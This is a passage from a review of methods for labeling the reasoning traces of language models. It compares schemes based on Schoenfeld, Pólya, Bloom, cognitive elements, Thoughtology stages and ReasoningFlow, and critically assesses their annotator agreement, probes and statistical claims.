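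Li, Fan and colleagues also conclude that distilled models inherit the structure of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The three distilled models have shares close to DeepSeek-R1's, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B explores far more than Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the same family. But Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-32B are even closer to DeepSeek-R1. About 5% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens would need a different label to match Phi-4-Reasoning's shares, compared with 6 to 7% for the distilled models. The similarity may therefore be common to reasoning models on these problems rather than specific to those that learned from DeepSeek-R1.

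### The order of the episodes

To compare responses of different lengths, the researchers divided each one into 25 equal parts. For each label, they calculated what fraction of its tokens fell in each part. If a response contains 200 Verify tokens and 20 of them are in the last part, the value for that part is 0.10. This shows when a label tends to occur, regardless of how common it is.

In the open reasoning models, Read drops sharply after the opening. Analyze, Plan and Explore also come mostly early but decline more gradually. Implement peaks in the middle, Verify rises steadily, and Monitor is most frequent near the beginning and end. Answer stays rare until the end. Li, Fan and colleagues call this pattern a "cognitive heartbeat". The pattern is an average over many responses, so a single trace could go through several rounds of planning and checking without resembling it.

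The team also looked for short sequences of labels that distinguish reasoning traces from ordinary responses. They scored each sequence by its mutual information:

I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) · log[p(x, g) / (p(x) · p(g))]

Here X is whether a sequence appears anywhere in a response, and G is the group the response belongs to. The score is 0 if X provides no information about G. The most distinctive sequences were Explore followed by Monitor (0.251) and Monitor followed by Explore (0.241), and both were typical of reasoning traces. Verify followed by Explore also ranked high, which suggests that a check often leads to new ideas instead of ending the search.

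This score can mislead when one group's responses are longer than the other's. A response of 10,000 tokens has many more chances to contain any given sequence than one of 1,000 tokens, even if the labels in both are in random order. The conclusion is still plausible because Explore makes up a much higher share of reasoning traces, but comparing excerpts of equal length would give better evidence.

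### Correct answers and shorter traces

One of the paper's two case studies asks which patterns go with correct answers. It uses 500 responses from five open reasoning models. The researchers described each response by its length, the share of each label, and the number of times each label followed each other one. They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The vector x contains the features, each scaled to the same spread, and w contains their weights. The fitting method penalizes large weights, so features that help little get a weight of zero. A weight of 0.41 means that raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.41, or about 1.5, if the other features stay the same.

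The largest positive weights were for Explore followed by Monitor (0.41) and Explore followed by Analyze (0.31). The largest negative weights were for the overall share of Explore (−0.54), Explore followed by Verify (−0.45) and Explore followed by Answer (−0.41). Li, Fan and colleagues interpret this to mean that exploration helps when it is followed by monitoring or analysis, and is risky when the model goes straight to a check or an answer.

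The regression can't establish that. None of the features measures how hard a problem is, and a hard problem probably causes both more exploration and more wrong answers. The researchers also don't report how well the regression predicts correctness on new responses. With more than 70 features and 500 responses to only 100 problems, some of the weights could easily change in another sample. The result is a reasonable source of hypotheses to test in experiments that alter the traces.

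The other case study compares R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three versions that other researchers trained to reason more briefly. L1 learned to keep to a requested length, ThinkPrune was trained under a token limit, and Arora and Zanette's model learned to use fewer tokens on easy problems.

| Model | Tokens | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,897 | 26.9% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
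| L1 | 2,437 | 18.3% | 34.0% | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.8% | 39.4% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 28.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

All three models cut verification by more than they cut text overall. L1 wrote 75% fewer tokens in total but 85% fewer Verify tokens. Arora and Zanette's model kept its analysis and explored less, while L1 lost much of its analysis and exploration became a slightly larger share of its text. Comparing only lengths would miss these differences. Verification's share of the text fell in all three models but rose in Pardinas and colleagues' model when it learned to be brief, although the two studies used different labels and annotators.

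The paper adds that L1 lost the most loops, such as Analyze, Verify and then Analyze again, and that Arora and Zanette's model lost the fewest. This ranking has the same weakness as the comparison with ordinary responses, because it exactly follows the lengths of the models' responses. The paper also doesn't report how many problems each version solved, so it can't show whether the missing checks were useful.

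### Transfer within mathematics

Li, Fan and colleagues repeated the labeling on 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with four of the model configurations. Read made up 21.8% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens, up from 3.5% on the Olympiad-level problems, while the model's Verify share fell slightly, to 8.2%. Qwen3-32B's Verify share rose from 10.5% to 55.9% with reasoning on, but the model produced no Explore or Verify text with reasoning off.

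The researchers see this as support for the framework's generality, because reasoning models still explored and verified more than the others. But two models with almost the same label shares on hard problems had very different shares on easy ones. Label shares therefore describe a model only on a particular kind of problem. The gold set came entirely from Omni-MATH, so GPT-5 may also have labeled some of Qwen's short, easy steps differently than a person would.

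Within Omni-MATH, the shares varied less. Verify ranged from 11.4% in applied mathematics to 19.6% in geometry, and Implement from 28.0% in precalculus to 35.6% in calculus. The same breakdown puts Monitor at 4.9 to 13.0%, while no model in the main table exceeds 3.0%. The two tables therefore can't both be simple averages of the same labels, so these figures should be treated with some caution.

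Agreement between a model annotator and humans has the best evidence of the three senses of transfer. GPT-5 matched the human labels about equally well on reasoning traces (86.0%) and ordinary responses (89.3%), on harder problems than the SAT's and with text from many models. The similar shares across seven open reasoning models are good evidence of transfer in the second sense, between models, but only on problems of similar difficulty. Nobody has shown transfer in the third sense for these labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their BERT classifier only on DeepSeek-R1's SAT responses, and neither paper reports testing it on another model's responses or a different set of problems.

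Neither paper covers a subject outside mathematics. The guidebook would need changes before anyone could use it on another subject, because it describes Implement as "doing" the math and reserves Plan for steps in solving a mathematics problem. To label a legal or medical trace, annotators would first have to decide what counts as carrying out a plan when there is nothing to calculate.

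## Labels taken from Pólya, Bloom and cognitive science

Besides Schoenfeld's episodes, researchers have drawn labels from the mathematician George Pólya's four stages of problem solving, from Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to classify learning goals, and from various concepts in cognitive science.

The study based on Pólya gives careful evidence that functional labels correspond to something in a model's activations. The Bloom study reports very high agreement between annotators, and the cognitive science study compares models with people on the same problems. All three describe a model's text with words for human mental acts, such as "recall" and "evaluate", which can lead readers to infer more than the text supports.

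### Pólya's stages and eight operations

Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) divides problem solving into understanding the problem, planning a solution, carrying out the plan and looking back. Jeong and colleagues divided these stages into 28 labels and used eight of them, which they call operations, in their main analysis. The examples in the table come from the paper, and some are shortened.

| Stage | Operation | What the segment does | Example |
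|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Extraction | Repeats given information | "Two numbers add up to 10" |
| Understanding | Direct mapping | Turns a statement into symbols | "x is greater than 3" becomes x > 3 |
| Planning | Decomposition | Splits the problem into smaller ones | Dividing a heptagon into triangles |
| Carrying out | Recall | Retrieves a formula, definition or rule | A = πr² |
| Carrying out | Deduction | Draws a conclusion from premises | x > 3 and x is an integer, so x ≥ 4 |
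| Carrying out | Algebraic manipulation | Transforms an expression | x + y = 10 becomes y = 10 − x |
| Carrying out | Arithmetic computation | Calculates with numbers | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Looking back | Final answer | Presents the result | "Therefore, the values are x = 3 and y = 7." |

None of the eight operations covers doubt or checking, so the "looking back" stage only covers giving the answer. The full set includes four labels for checking: strategy validation, error detection, dimensional analysis (checking units) and extreme-case testing. GPT-5, the model annotator, gave these labels to 742 of about 15,350 segments from Qwen3-8B, or just under 5%. Jeong and colleagues chose the eight operations because they occur frequently. But in Qwen3-8B's traces, strategy validation was more common than decomposition, which is one of the eight (490 segments against 285), although it was rarer in the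 other two models' traces. The full set has no label for expressing doubt or abandoning an approach. The prompt also told GPT-5 to leave filler and transitions unlabeled, so many uses of "Wait" probably received no label.

The team's selection of traces further reduced the doubt and checking in the data, because traces with many false starts were unlikely to be included. The team kept only responses with correct answers, 500 to 700 for each combination of model and dataset, and stopped each response at 4,096 tokens. That limit is less than half the average length of DeepSeek-R1's responses to Olympiad-level problems in Li, Fan and colleagues' study.

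In the human check, three annotators labeled 84 segments with the boundaries already drawn, up to 12 for each of the eight operations. All three chose the same label for 50 of the segments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.666. The annotators chose among eight labels, while GPT-5's prompt offered all 28, so the check can't measure how many deductions GPT-5 missed by giving them a label outside the eight, such as logical evaluation.

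### What the probes detect

Jeong and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's activations differ between operations. They fitted a probe for each model on part of the data and tested it on the rest. For each segment, they took the activations at one layer, either from the middle token or averaged over the segment. They compressed these to 128 numbers, and then to seven chosen to separate the eight labels as well as possible. The direction for a label *c* is

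d = (μ_c − μ_rest) / ‖μ_c − μ_rest‖

Here μ_c is the average of the training segments with that label, μ_rest is the average of all the others, and the denominator scales the direction *d* to length 1. A new segment *z* gets the score z · d, which is high if *z* lies far along *d*. This resembles the difference of means that Venhoff and colleagues used for steering.

An area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.937 means that a random segment with a given label outscores a random segment without it 93.7% of the time, averaged over the eight labels. AUROC only measures ranking, so this figure can't be compared with the macro-F1 of 0.71 for the probe in *Thought Anchors*, which assigned labels.

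A probe could score well by detecting a segment's vocabulary, since "Therefore" often introduces an answer, or by detecting its position in the trace. To check for this, the team trained one classifier on the segment's words alone and another on its position alone.

| Model | Position | Words | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
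| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Words and position both help identify a segment's operation, but activations do better for every model. Qwen3-8B's probe still scored 0.919 on segments containing vocabulary typical of a different operation, and it scored between 0.916 and 0.973 when the comparison was limited to segments from the same fifth of the trace. The lowest score, 0.816, was for arithmetic among segments full of digits and symbols, but that test included only ten arithmetic segments.

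The team also checked whether the method would find structure in any set of labels. GPT-5 labeled passages from the first Harry Potter novel as question, response, assertion, speculation or information. Averaged over the layers, the probe for these labels scored 0.551, barely above chance, compared with 0.936 for the reasoning operations. This is a useful control, though the score may be low because GPT-5 labeled the novel less consistently.

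These results don't show that the activations contain information about the operation beyond what is in the text. The word classifiers only counted words, ignoring their order and everything before the segment. GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text alone, so a classifier given the whole trace might do as well as one given the activations. A model also has to keep track of the function of what it has written to continue sensibly. When Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a segment from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, the score for the segment's operation fell, so the signal depends partly on earlier text.

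The probe detects which operation a segment expresses, whether or not the model performs it correctly. On traces with wrong answers, it scored 0.955 for segments containing a factual error and 0.971 for comparable segments without one.

Jeong and colleagues applied the probe they had trained on Qwen3-8B, without retraining, to that model's answers on two new sets of problems. It scored 0.948 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the probe transferred from mathematics and theorem questions to other sciences. They did not test a trained probe on a different model, where the same position in the activations might not represent the same thing. For Llama-3-8B they fitted a new probe, so its score of 0.958 doesn't show transfer.

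### Bloom's six levels

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) labels traces with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which run from simple to complex. Most of the examples below come from the paper's labeling prompt, which includes a problem about a man who loses golf balls.

| Level | What the segment does | Example |
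|---|---|---|
| Remember | Restates or recalls information unchanged | "On Tuesday, he lost 23." |
| Understand | Interprets, infers or explains | "I need to find out how many he has left" |
| Apply | Carries out a procedure | "35 - 2 = 33" |
| Analyze | Breaks the problem into related parts | "First, let's figure out how many he had after Tuesday." |
| Evaluate | Judges a result or method | "Let me double-check to make sure I didn't make a mistake." |
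| Create | Invents a new structure or strategy | Constructing a counterexample to an argument |

The levels divide text differently from Schoenfeld's episodes. Copying a fact from the question counts as Remember and paraphrasing the question counts as Understand, but both are Read in Schoenfeld's scheme. The example for Analyze announces an intermediate target, so it would be Plan under Schoenfeld's labels and subgoal setting under Gandhi and colleagues'. Planning belongs to Create in the taxonomy itself, but the prompt reserves Create for a "genuinely new path". Partly for this reason, Create made up less than 1% of the steps in every model's mathematical traces.

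The researchers collected traces from seven models: DeepSeek-R1, three smaller models distilled from it, two Qwen3 models and Phi-4-Reasoning. The main problems were 3,138 mathematics questions, from grade-school to competition level. The researchers added 250 questions on formal fallacies, which ask whether an argument is logically valid, and 250 on hyperbaton, which ask which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order.

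Llama-3.3-70B divided each trace into segments and labeled them. It started a new segment whenever the function changed, so a segment could be a clause or several sentences. A segment that involved several levels was labeled with the highest one, so a recalculation that served as a check was labeled Evaluate rather than Apply.

Two people, one of them an author, independently labeled 1,633 segments from 100 samples. Cohen's kappa was 0.893 between them, and 0.917 and 0.913 between each of them and Llama. These are among the highest values for any scheme, but Llama had already divided the text wherever it detected a change of function, which removed many of the mixed cases that cause disagreement. One author inspected the boundaries in 50 samples without measuring agreement. The kappas also pool all the tasks. If the 100 samples were drawn in proportion to dataset size, only about 14 came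 from the two tasks outside mathematics.

### Profiles by model and task

In mathematics, Evaluate became more common toward the end of the trace, and Apply was the largest category for six of the seven models. The exception was Phi-4-Reasoning, where Remember made up 28.4% of steps, compared with 9 to 14% for the others. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues read some of its traces and found that it often ended by repeatedly restating the answer and format it was about to give. The high figure therefore reflects repetition at least as much as recall of knowledge.

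This case also shows how much the similarity between two models can depend on the labels. About 17% of DeepSeek-R1's steps would need a different Bloom level to match Phi-4-Reasoning's profile. Under Schoenfeld's labels, the figure was only about 5% of tokens, but that study used harder problems, which may explain some of the difference.

The profiles varied more between tasks. In mathematical traces, much of the middle was Apply. Traces on formal fallacies contained more Analyze and Understand, because the models first translated the premises into logical form. For example, one question has the premise that being a cousin of Chris is sufficient for not being a son of Kermit, and the conclusion that anyone who isn't Kermit's son is Chris's cousin. The model puts both statements into symbols (Analyze and Understand), identifies the error (Evaluate), and then invents a counterexample, a daughter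 of Kermit who isn't Chris's cousin (Create).

In traces on adjective order, Understand and Remember were common early, as the models interpreted the question and recalled the rule that opinion comes before size, age, shape, color and origin. Analyze peaked soon after, as they sorted words such as "silly" and "Mexican" into these categories. Apply stayed low throughout. Both tasks had more Evaluate in the middle of the trace than mathematics did, which makes sense because the task itself is to judge an argument or a phrase.

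These differences are plausible, but the prompts may have increased them. Each of the two extra tasks had its own worked example. The example for formal fallacies labels a counterexample as Create, even though looking for counterexamples is a standard way to test an argument. This probably contributed to the small rise in Create labels that the paper reports for that task. In a sample trace about a "silly old prismlike Mexican sock", several of Llama's stated reasons repeat the worked example word for word. Labeling all the tasks with the same set of examples would show how much of the difference comes from the traces.

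Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also used the labels to predict whether a mathematical answer was correct. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.613. Adding the share of each level and the transitions between levels raised it to 0.676, but accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%. Moving from Apply to Evaluate was associated with correct answers, while alternating between Analyze and Evaluate was associated with wrong ones. The labels therefore contain some information about correctness, but too little to judge a single trace.

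### Twenty-eight cognitive elements

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collect a much larger set of concepts from research on problem solving, memory and self-monitoring. They call these concepts "elements" and sort them into four groups.

| Group | What it covers | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | Properties of any valid reasoning | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
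| Meta-cognitive controls | Choosing and monitoring an approach | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Reasoning representations | How the reasoner organizes knowledge | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organization |
| Reasoning operations | Actions on that knowledge | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

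Verification here means checking a particular step, while evaluation means judging whether the whole approach is working. Evaluation is close to what Schoenfeld meant by monitoring.

Many of the elements don't describe the function of a segment, the way "verify" or "backtrack" does. Logical coherence, for example, is a property of a whole argument. The scheme therefore doesn't divide a trace into parts. For each of the 28 elements, GPT-4.1 marks the passages that show it, which can overlap, and scores the whole trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present).

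It is unclear how reliable these scores are, because the paper gives no agreement figure for the finished labels. During development, two people scored a pilot set of recordings, and the team kept the lower score where they differed. The same two people then reviewed GPT-4.1's labels over several rounds while the team revised the prompts. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.593 for a separate exercise, in which two people and GPT-4.1 recorded which elements research papers had studied.

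This scheme covers the widest range of tasks so far. Sixteen models answered 10,597 text problems, including calculations, factual questions, troubleshooting, design and moral or political dilemmas. Another model answered 4,660 questions about audio recordings. A further 18,000 traces about images come from a training dataset that other models helped write, so they don't show how any one model reasons. The coverage is uneven. Calculations and factual recall account for about three quarters of the problems, and only 539 text problems are ill-structured, with vague goals or no single right answer.

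### Comparing models with people

To compare people and models directly, Li, Kargupta and colleagues wrote 30 problems that require no expertise. Ten were mathematical story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. In one of the open-ended cases, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. The team recorded 236 people thinking aloud, which produced 1,346 usable transcripts, and collected 450 traces from 15 models.

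Longer traces have more room for every element, and the models' traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326. The team therefore adjusted each score *s* for the number of words *w*:

s′ = s · log(368) / log(w)

The median trace was 368 words long. A score of 2 becomes about 2.6 in a trace of 100 words and 1.7 in one of 1,000.

After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were still more common in the models' traces. Context awareness and self-awareness were more common in people's, by 21.6% and 7.5%. Some of the difference may come from comparing the models' writing with people's speech. Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge that people thinking aloud don't mention well-practiced steps.

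The next table shows how the adjusted scores changed from story problems to open-ended cases.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Sequential organization | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

People and models both reasoned less step by step on the open-ended cases. The models' traces also contained much less monitoring, while people's contained about as much as on the other problems. The paper attributes this difference to models having learned to check their work on problems with verifiable answers, so that they check less when there is nothing to recalculate. This is plausible, but the models' scores also had more room to drop, because they were higher than people's on verification and evaluation across the 30 problems.

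An earlier workshop abstract of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, based on only 54 human recordings, claimed that models narrow to rigid sequential processing on ill-structured problems. That conclusion did not hold up in the larger comparison, where sequential organization declined by a similar amount in humans and models.

Logical coherence separated correct from incorrect answers much better in people than in models. People averaged 1.81 when correct and 1.02 when incorrect, while for models the difference was only 0.17. A reader who trusts a model's trace because it is coherent could therefore easily miss an error. However, GPT-4.1 both scored the elements and judged the answers, and on problems without a fixed answer it compared each answer with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It might have marked down rambling transcripts for both coherence and correctness,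 which would exaggerate the link between the two in people.

The team also tested whether the elements could be used to improve answers. For each type of problem, they identified a sequence of elements typical of successful traces, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, and placed these before the question. The five most capable models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all problem types. But the instructions for dilemmas ran to 1,215 words and contained concrete advice from Claude, such as identifying the affected parties. The test included no comparison with equally detailed advice that wasn't based on the elements, so it can't show that the sequence caused the gain.

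### Human terms for model text

All three schemes are open, to different degrees, to the objection that using one label for both human and model text can make it seem that the same mental act took place, when the annotator has observed only similar wording. When a person thinking aloud says "I am not good at this type of problems", self-awareness is a reasonable label because the speaker probably remembers struggling with similar problems. A model might write the same sentence because such sentences are common in its training text. The label Remember is misleading in this way when it is applied to Phi-4-Reasoning's repeated announcements of its answer, because it makes a repetitive ending sound like a search of memory.

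Jeong and colleagues answer this objection by claiming only to label functions expressed in text. Most of their terms, such as algebraic manipulation, also describe something visible in the text. Even so, they conclude that the correspondence between text and activations is "faithful", a stronger claim than a correlation with GPT-5's labels can support. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues refer to the type of thinking a model uses at each step, and they do not address the objection when they discuss limitations.

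Li, Kargupta and colleagues address this problem most directly. They point out that psychologists faced it with people, whose spoken accounts may not match how they reasoned. Psychologists responded by labeling each remark as an operation and comparing it with an independent record of the process. The paper proposes a similar test for models, such as changing the outcome of a verification step and observing whether the answer changes. This is a good reply to the claim that such labels can never tell us anything about models. But the paper leaves the test to future work, so it doesn't yet justify treating the 28 elements as processes inside a model.

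Readers can test a finding by replacing each label with a description of the text it marks. The finding that traces on formal fallacies contain more analysis still holds, because it means that they contain more text breaking arguments into parts. The finding that models monitor themselves less on open-ended problems becomes the weaker claim that they write less about their progress. A model can check its work without writing about it, as Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model apparently did late in training.

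## Labels for whole traces, paragraphs and parts of sentences

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' annotator started a new segment wherever the function changed, which probably made it easier for people to agree on the labels. Other researchers have given a whole trace one label, divided traces into a few long stages, or split single sentences in two. Annotators agreed least on whole traces and most on parts of sentences. Smaller segments probably helped, because each contains fewer functions, but the studies also used different labels and kinds of annotators.

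### Where to divide a trace

Most researchers divide traces at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper on having several models evaluate a trace together. This takes almost no computation and gives the same boundaries every time. A language model could instead divide the trace where the meaning changes, but the boundaries may differ between runs and the model may alter the text. *Reasoning Jury* therefore divides at blank lines, but only where a sentence ends just before them, which helps keep code and long algebraic derivations in one piece.

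Few researchers have tested whether blank lines fall in the right places to separate steps, as *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges while using them. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, which labels text by mental process, provides the most direct test. Of its labeled paragraphs, 82.2% contained one category, about 16% two, and 2% more than two.

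The researchers then divided 100 of the traces into sentences. The share of segments with a single category rose from 73.2% to 89.0%, but the number of segments per trace also rose, from 111.7 to 182.3, which made labeling 63% more expensive. The mix of labels changed little. The largest shifts were a 6.15% increase in a category that covers derivations and a 3.34% decrease in one for organizing information.

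The paper concludes that paragraphs are a practical compromise. That is reasonable for estimating how common each label is, but less so for finding a particular check or change of plan, because more than a quarter of the paragraphs in those 100 traces contained a function that a single label would leave out. So did 11% of the sentences. The test also doesn't show whether people agree more on sentences than on paragraphs, because it measured only how many categories each segment contained.

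### One label for a whole trace

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* tests models on 200 short arguments, including some for which formal logic and everyday judgment lead to different answers. In standard logic, "You are obliged to tell the truth" implies "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", but few people would accept that inference. On such arguments, a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a version without reasoning training that was prompted to work step by step.

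The researchers wanted to know whether the two versions also reasoned in different styles. They took 34 responses from each, and two people independently gave every response one of four labels:

- Formal: the text relies on logical structure, such as formulas or rules of inference.
- Everyday: it relies on intuition or ordinary interpretation.
- Undetermined: it explicitly expresses uncertainty.
- Mixed: it contains both formal and everyday elements.

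Labels for whole traces describe a style rather than a function. A reader would learn little from a single functional label, because most traces include restating the problem, drawing inferences and giving an answer.

Cohen's kappa was only 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the model without reasoning training. Most disagreements were between Formal and Mixed, but one annotator labeled a response about recycling Everyday and the other labeled it Mixed. In that response, the model without reasoning training had to decide whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. It objected that burning plastic at home is harmful, mentioned the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", and answered no. Both labels are understandable, because the definition of Mixed doesn't specify how much formal reasoning a response must contain.

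The annotators had also answered three yes-or-no questions about whether each response contained explicit logical expressions, everyday cues such as "normally", or statements of uncertainty. The researchers used these answers to revise the labels. A response with only logical expressions became Formal, one with only everyday cues became Everyday, one with both became Conflict, and anything else became Undetermined. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other model. Nobody relabeled the text, so the improvement came from replacing the annotators' overall judgment with a fixed rule for combining their yes-or-no answers.

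The paper goes too far in concluding that the annotators agreed on the cues in the reasoning model's traces and differed only in how they combined them. A fixed rule always gives the same label for the same cues, so any remaining disagreement must come from the cues, and a kappa of 0.48 leaves a lot of it. The improvement in agreement is also small, about four more traces out of 34 if chance agreement was 40% under both sets of labels. The meaning of Undetermined also changed, since it now includes responses with no cues.

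### Four stages of a trace

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, divided traces into long stages. They found that DeepSeek-R1's line breaks did not consistently match units of thought, so they read its traces and looked for recurring patterns. Research on human problem solving, including Pólya's, helped motivate the stages and gave them something to compare the model with. They named four:

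- Problem definition: the model restates the problem, usually ending with what it needs to find.
- Bloom: the model makes its first full attempt, breaking the problem into parts and reaching an interim answer.
- Reconstruction: the model reconsiders an assumption, looks for an error or tries another approach, often after "Wait" or "Alternatively". This stage can occur many times.
- Final decision: the model expresses confidence and gives its answer.

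In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 has to work out how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half that much white. The trace restates the question (problem definition) and calculates that 2 + 1 = 3 (bloom). It then checks several times whether "half that much" could mean something else (reconstruction), and ends with a statement of confidence that the answer is 3 (final decision). The bloom alone contains planning, interpretation and arithmetic, which a sentence-level scheme would label separately.

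GPT-4o labeled 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics problems, questions accompanied by text that might be wrong or distracting, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. The prompt included three hand-labeled examples. It also allowed the stage to change within a paragraph, so the scheme isn't strictly paragraph-based, although Lee and colleagues list it that way. The researchers inspected GPT-4o's labels but report no measure of agreement between people or between people and GPT-4o.

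The problem definition and the final decision were each about the same length on all four tasks. The total length varied greatly, mainly because DeepSeek-R1 spent much longer on reconstruction in some tasks than in others. The bloom was usually the longest single cycle, except on the task with distracting text, where the model gave an initial answer and then deliberated at length about what the user wanted.

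Marjanović and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning has a consistent structure. Part of that consistency comes from GPT-4o's labeling prompt, which limited each trace to one problem definition, one bloom and one final decision. An annotator who followed these instructions would find the same outline in almost any trace. The lengths of these parts are better evidence, because the prompt did not fix them. But they depend on where GPT-4o marked the end of the bloom, and nobody measured how consistently people would place that boundary.

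Reconstruction is also a very broad label. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It found the correct answer, 720, at the start. One later cycle used a different method and got 240, another repeated that method, another dropped a new idea partway, and the twentieth got 480. All of these later cycles are reconstructions. In their discussion, Marjanović and colleagues distinguish "re-blooms" (new approaches followed to an answer), "ruminations" (returns to ideas already examined) and abandonments, but the prompt given to GPT-4o had no separate labels for them.

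The four stages also appeared in one of two newer models. On competition mathematics, a Qwen3 reasoning model went through all four, with a relatively longer bloom. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without the characteristic reconstruction cycles. When asked to add three values of a function, it calculated the values, added them and stopped.

### Eight labels for parts of sentences

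Lee and colleagues label much smaller segments. Their scheme, ReasoningFlow, treats most sentences as single segments but splits a sentence when its clauses have different functions. It uses the label Context for the question and any other text from the user, and eight labels for the trace itself, shown here with examples from the paper.

| Label | What the segment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | States what to do next, in general or in detail | "But let me double-check." |
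| Fact | Recalls knowledge that is not in the question or in earlier segments | "2^10 is 1024." |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier segments, including by calculation | "So, there are no real solutions to the inequality." |
| Restatement | Repeats or paraphrases the question or an earlier segment | "The temperature is 25°C and the pressure is 1 atm." |
| Assumption | Introduces a premise that may be false | "Let's suppose, for the sake of contradiction" |
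| Example | Gives a concrete case of a general idea | "Take n=1:" |
| Reflection | Expresses an opinion or feeling about earlier segments | "This is confusing." |
| Conclusion | Asserts an interim or final answer to the question | "Final answer is 5." |

The label Assumption helps graders tell assumptions from errors. A proof by contradiction starts from a statement that it is meant to refute, so marking that statement as a mistake would misread the proof.

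The scheme records verification as a link between segments, since none of its eight labels covers it. "But let me double-check" is labeled Planning, and the sums that follow it are labeled Reasoning. A "verify" link runs from the claim in question to the plan to check it. Further links show whether a later segment supports or contradicts the claim.

An example from the first version of the scheme, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, shows why the links are useful. One sentence in a trace restates an earlier assumption, a rule about products in number theory (Restatement). The trace then contains the question "Is there a theorem that supports this?" (Planning), followed by the answer that the rule is a standard result (Fact). One link shows that the question is about the rule, and another shows that the answer supports it. Li, Zhang and colleagues' two-level episode labels would record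 that these sentences belong to a check, but not which claim they check.

### Splitting sentences

A chemistry trace contains a sentence that begins "I should also consider the possibility of forming 1-butene or other isomers" and ends by concluding that another compound is the only plausible product. The first half is Planning and the second is Reasoning, so the sentence becomes two segments.

Lee and colleagues' prompt for dividing traces also separates a plan from the execution that follows a colon, a fact from an inference based on it, and a result from a comment on it. But it keeps a sentence whole if the premise comes after the conclusion. To use a made-up example, "Since sulfuric acid is strong, it dissociates fully" would be split into a Fact and a Reasoning segment, while "It dissociates fully, since sulfuric acid is strong" would stay whole. A model that tends to put its reasons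 first will therefore appear to recall more facts, even if it uses the same ones.

When the researchers gave a language model an entire trace to divide, some of the segments didn't match the original text and others ran to more than 10,000 characters. They solved this by first dividing the trace into paragraphs with a simple rule and then having the model split each paragraph. Where the model had changed a character, they matched the segment back to the original.

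### Agreement on the small segments

The annotators reached an alpha of 0.885 on the 31 hand-labeled traces, which is far better agreement than for labels on whole traces. This alpha corresponds to raw agreement of about 92% if the eight labels were about as common as in the first version of the scheme, where Reasoning made up 43.9% of segments and Planning 24.0%.

However, the comparison favors ReasoningFlow because its annotators, all authors of the paper, labeled segments whose boundaries one of them had already drawn. The alpha therefore measures agreement on what a segment does, not on where it begins and ends. The most common disagreement was between Reasoning and another label. For example, one annotator labeled a sentence containing "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as Reasoning, and the other labeled it Planning.

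The researchers also gave the model annotators the human boundaries when testing them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on the eight labels, reached an alpha of 0.820 with the human labels. When a model drew its own boundaries and they differed from a person's, it was almost always because one had split a sentence that the other left whole. The model made the extra split nearly twice as often as the person. Lee and colleagues judged from examples that these differences had little effect on the overall structure. The differences would still affect simple counts of segments.

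The team then had Gemini models label 1,260 traces, in which five models each answered 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 science questions and 24 debating motions. The stronger Gemini model, used for the links, repeatedly failed on 289 traces, so Gemini 3 Flash labeled everything in those. Its links agreed less with the human labels (an alpha of 0.607, against 0.677 for the stronger model), so the links in almost a quarter of the traces are probably less reliable. The labeling cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 per trace, mostly because the models had to look for links separately for each segment.

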